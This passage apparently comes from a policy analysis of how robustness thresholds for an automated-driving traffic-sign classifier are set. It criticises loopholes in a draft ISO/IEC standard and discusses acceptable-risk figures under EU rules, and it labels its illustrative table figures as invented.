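$$f_{\max}=\frac{H}{\lambda\,a\,s}$$

where H is the acceptable number of such crashes per hour of driving. All the numbers in the following table are invented. H is one crash in 100 million hours for each row.

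| Misreading | Signs per hour | Share altered | Chance of a serious crash | Largest acceptable share misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign missed | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Stop sign missed, more attacks | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Falling-rocks sign missed | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No limit |
| Falling-rocks sign read as a higher speed limit | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

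The acceptable share for stop signs falls from 50% to 0.5% when attacks become a hundred times as common, even if the classifier and the car stay the same. Nobody can measure how often attacks will happen from past driving, so a threshold derived this way needs either a safety margin or the assumption that an attack will happen.

Kerbstone misreads 72% of the attacked falling-rocks signs. This is acceptable under the third row if the car merely misses the warning, but the classifier would be far outside the limit in the last row if attackers could turn most of those errors into a higher speed limit. Poor accuracy on a rare class is therefore not always dangerous, but the average over 40 classes does not show when it is.

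An accuracy threshold doesn't protect the rare class if it applies only to the average. Kerbstone's robust accuracy on its original test set is 62%, so it passes an overall threshold of 60%, but it fails a threshold of 50% for every class because its score for falling-rocks signs is 28%. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 permits both tests. A developer who sets a separate threshold for each class can also pass by setting the one for falling-rocks signs at 25%.

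The draft's rule for performance drops counts a system as robust if its performance falls by less than the threshold when conditions change. Under attack, Kerbstone's accuracy on falling-rocks signs falls by 44 points, from 72% to 28%. A classifier that never recognised these signs would pass because it would have no accuracy to lose. To prevent this, the developer would also need to set a minimum for the remaining accuracy.

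The draft's pass rule has another loophole because it ignores sampling error, comparing the measured failure rate with the threshold without requiring a confidence interval. A defence that passes all five tests of a rare sign meets any threshold, although its true failure rate could be as high as 45%. Requiring the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold would fix this without imposing the same threshold on every product.

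EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. Confirming that rate through test driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. The rate also combines all roads, signs and weather, so a manufacturer could meet it with a car that is dangerous in rare conditions.

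The reply therefore justifies setting different thresholds for different uses, but it doesn't justify leaving every choice to the developer. Under the draft standard, the developer chooses which classes to test separately, the attack and the pass mark, provided it documents its reasons. An independent assessor could challenge those choices, but for road-traffic systems on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Buyers can still use their contracts to specify the attack procedure, the required confidence level and a minimum for each class.
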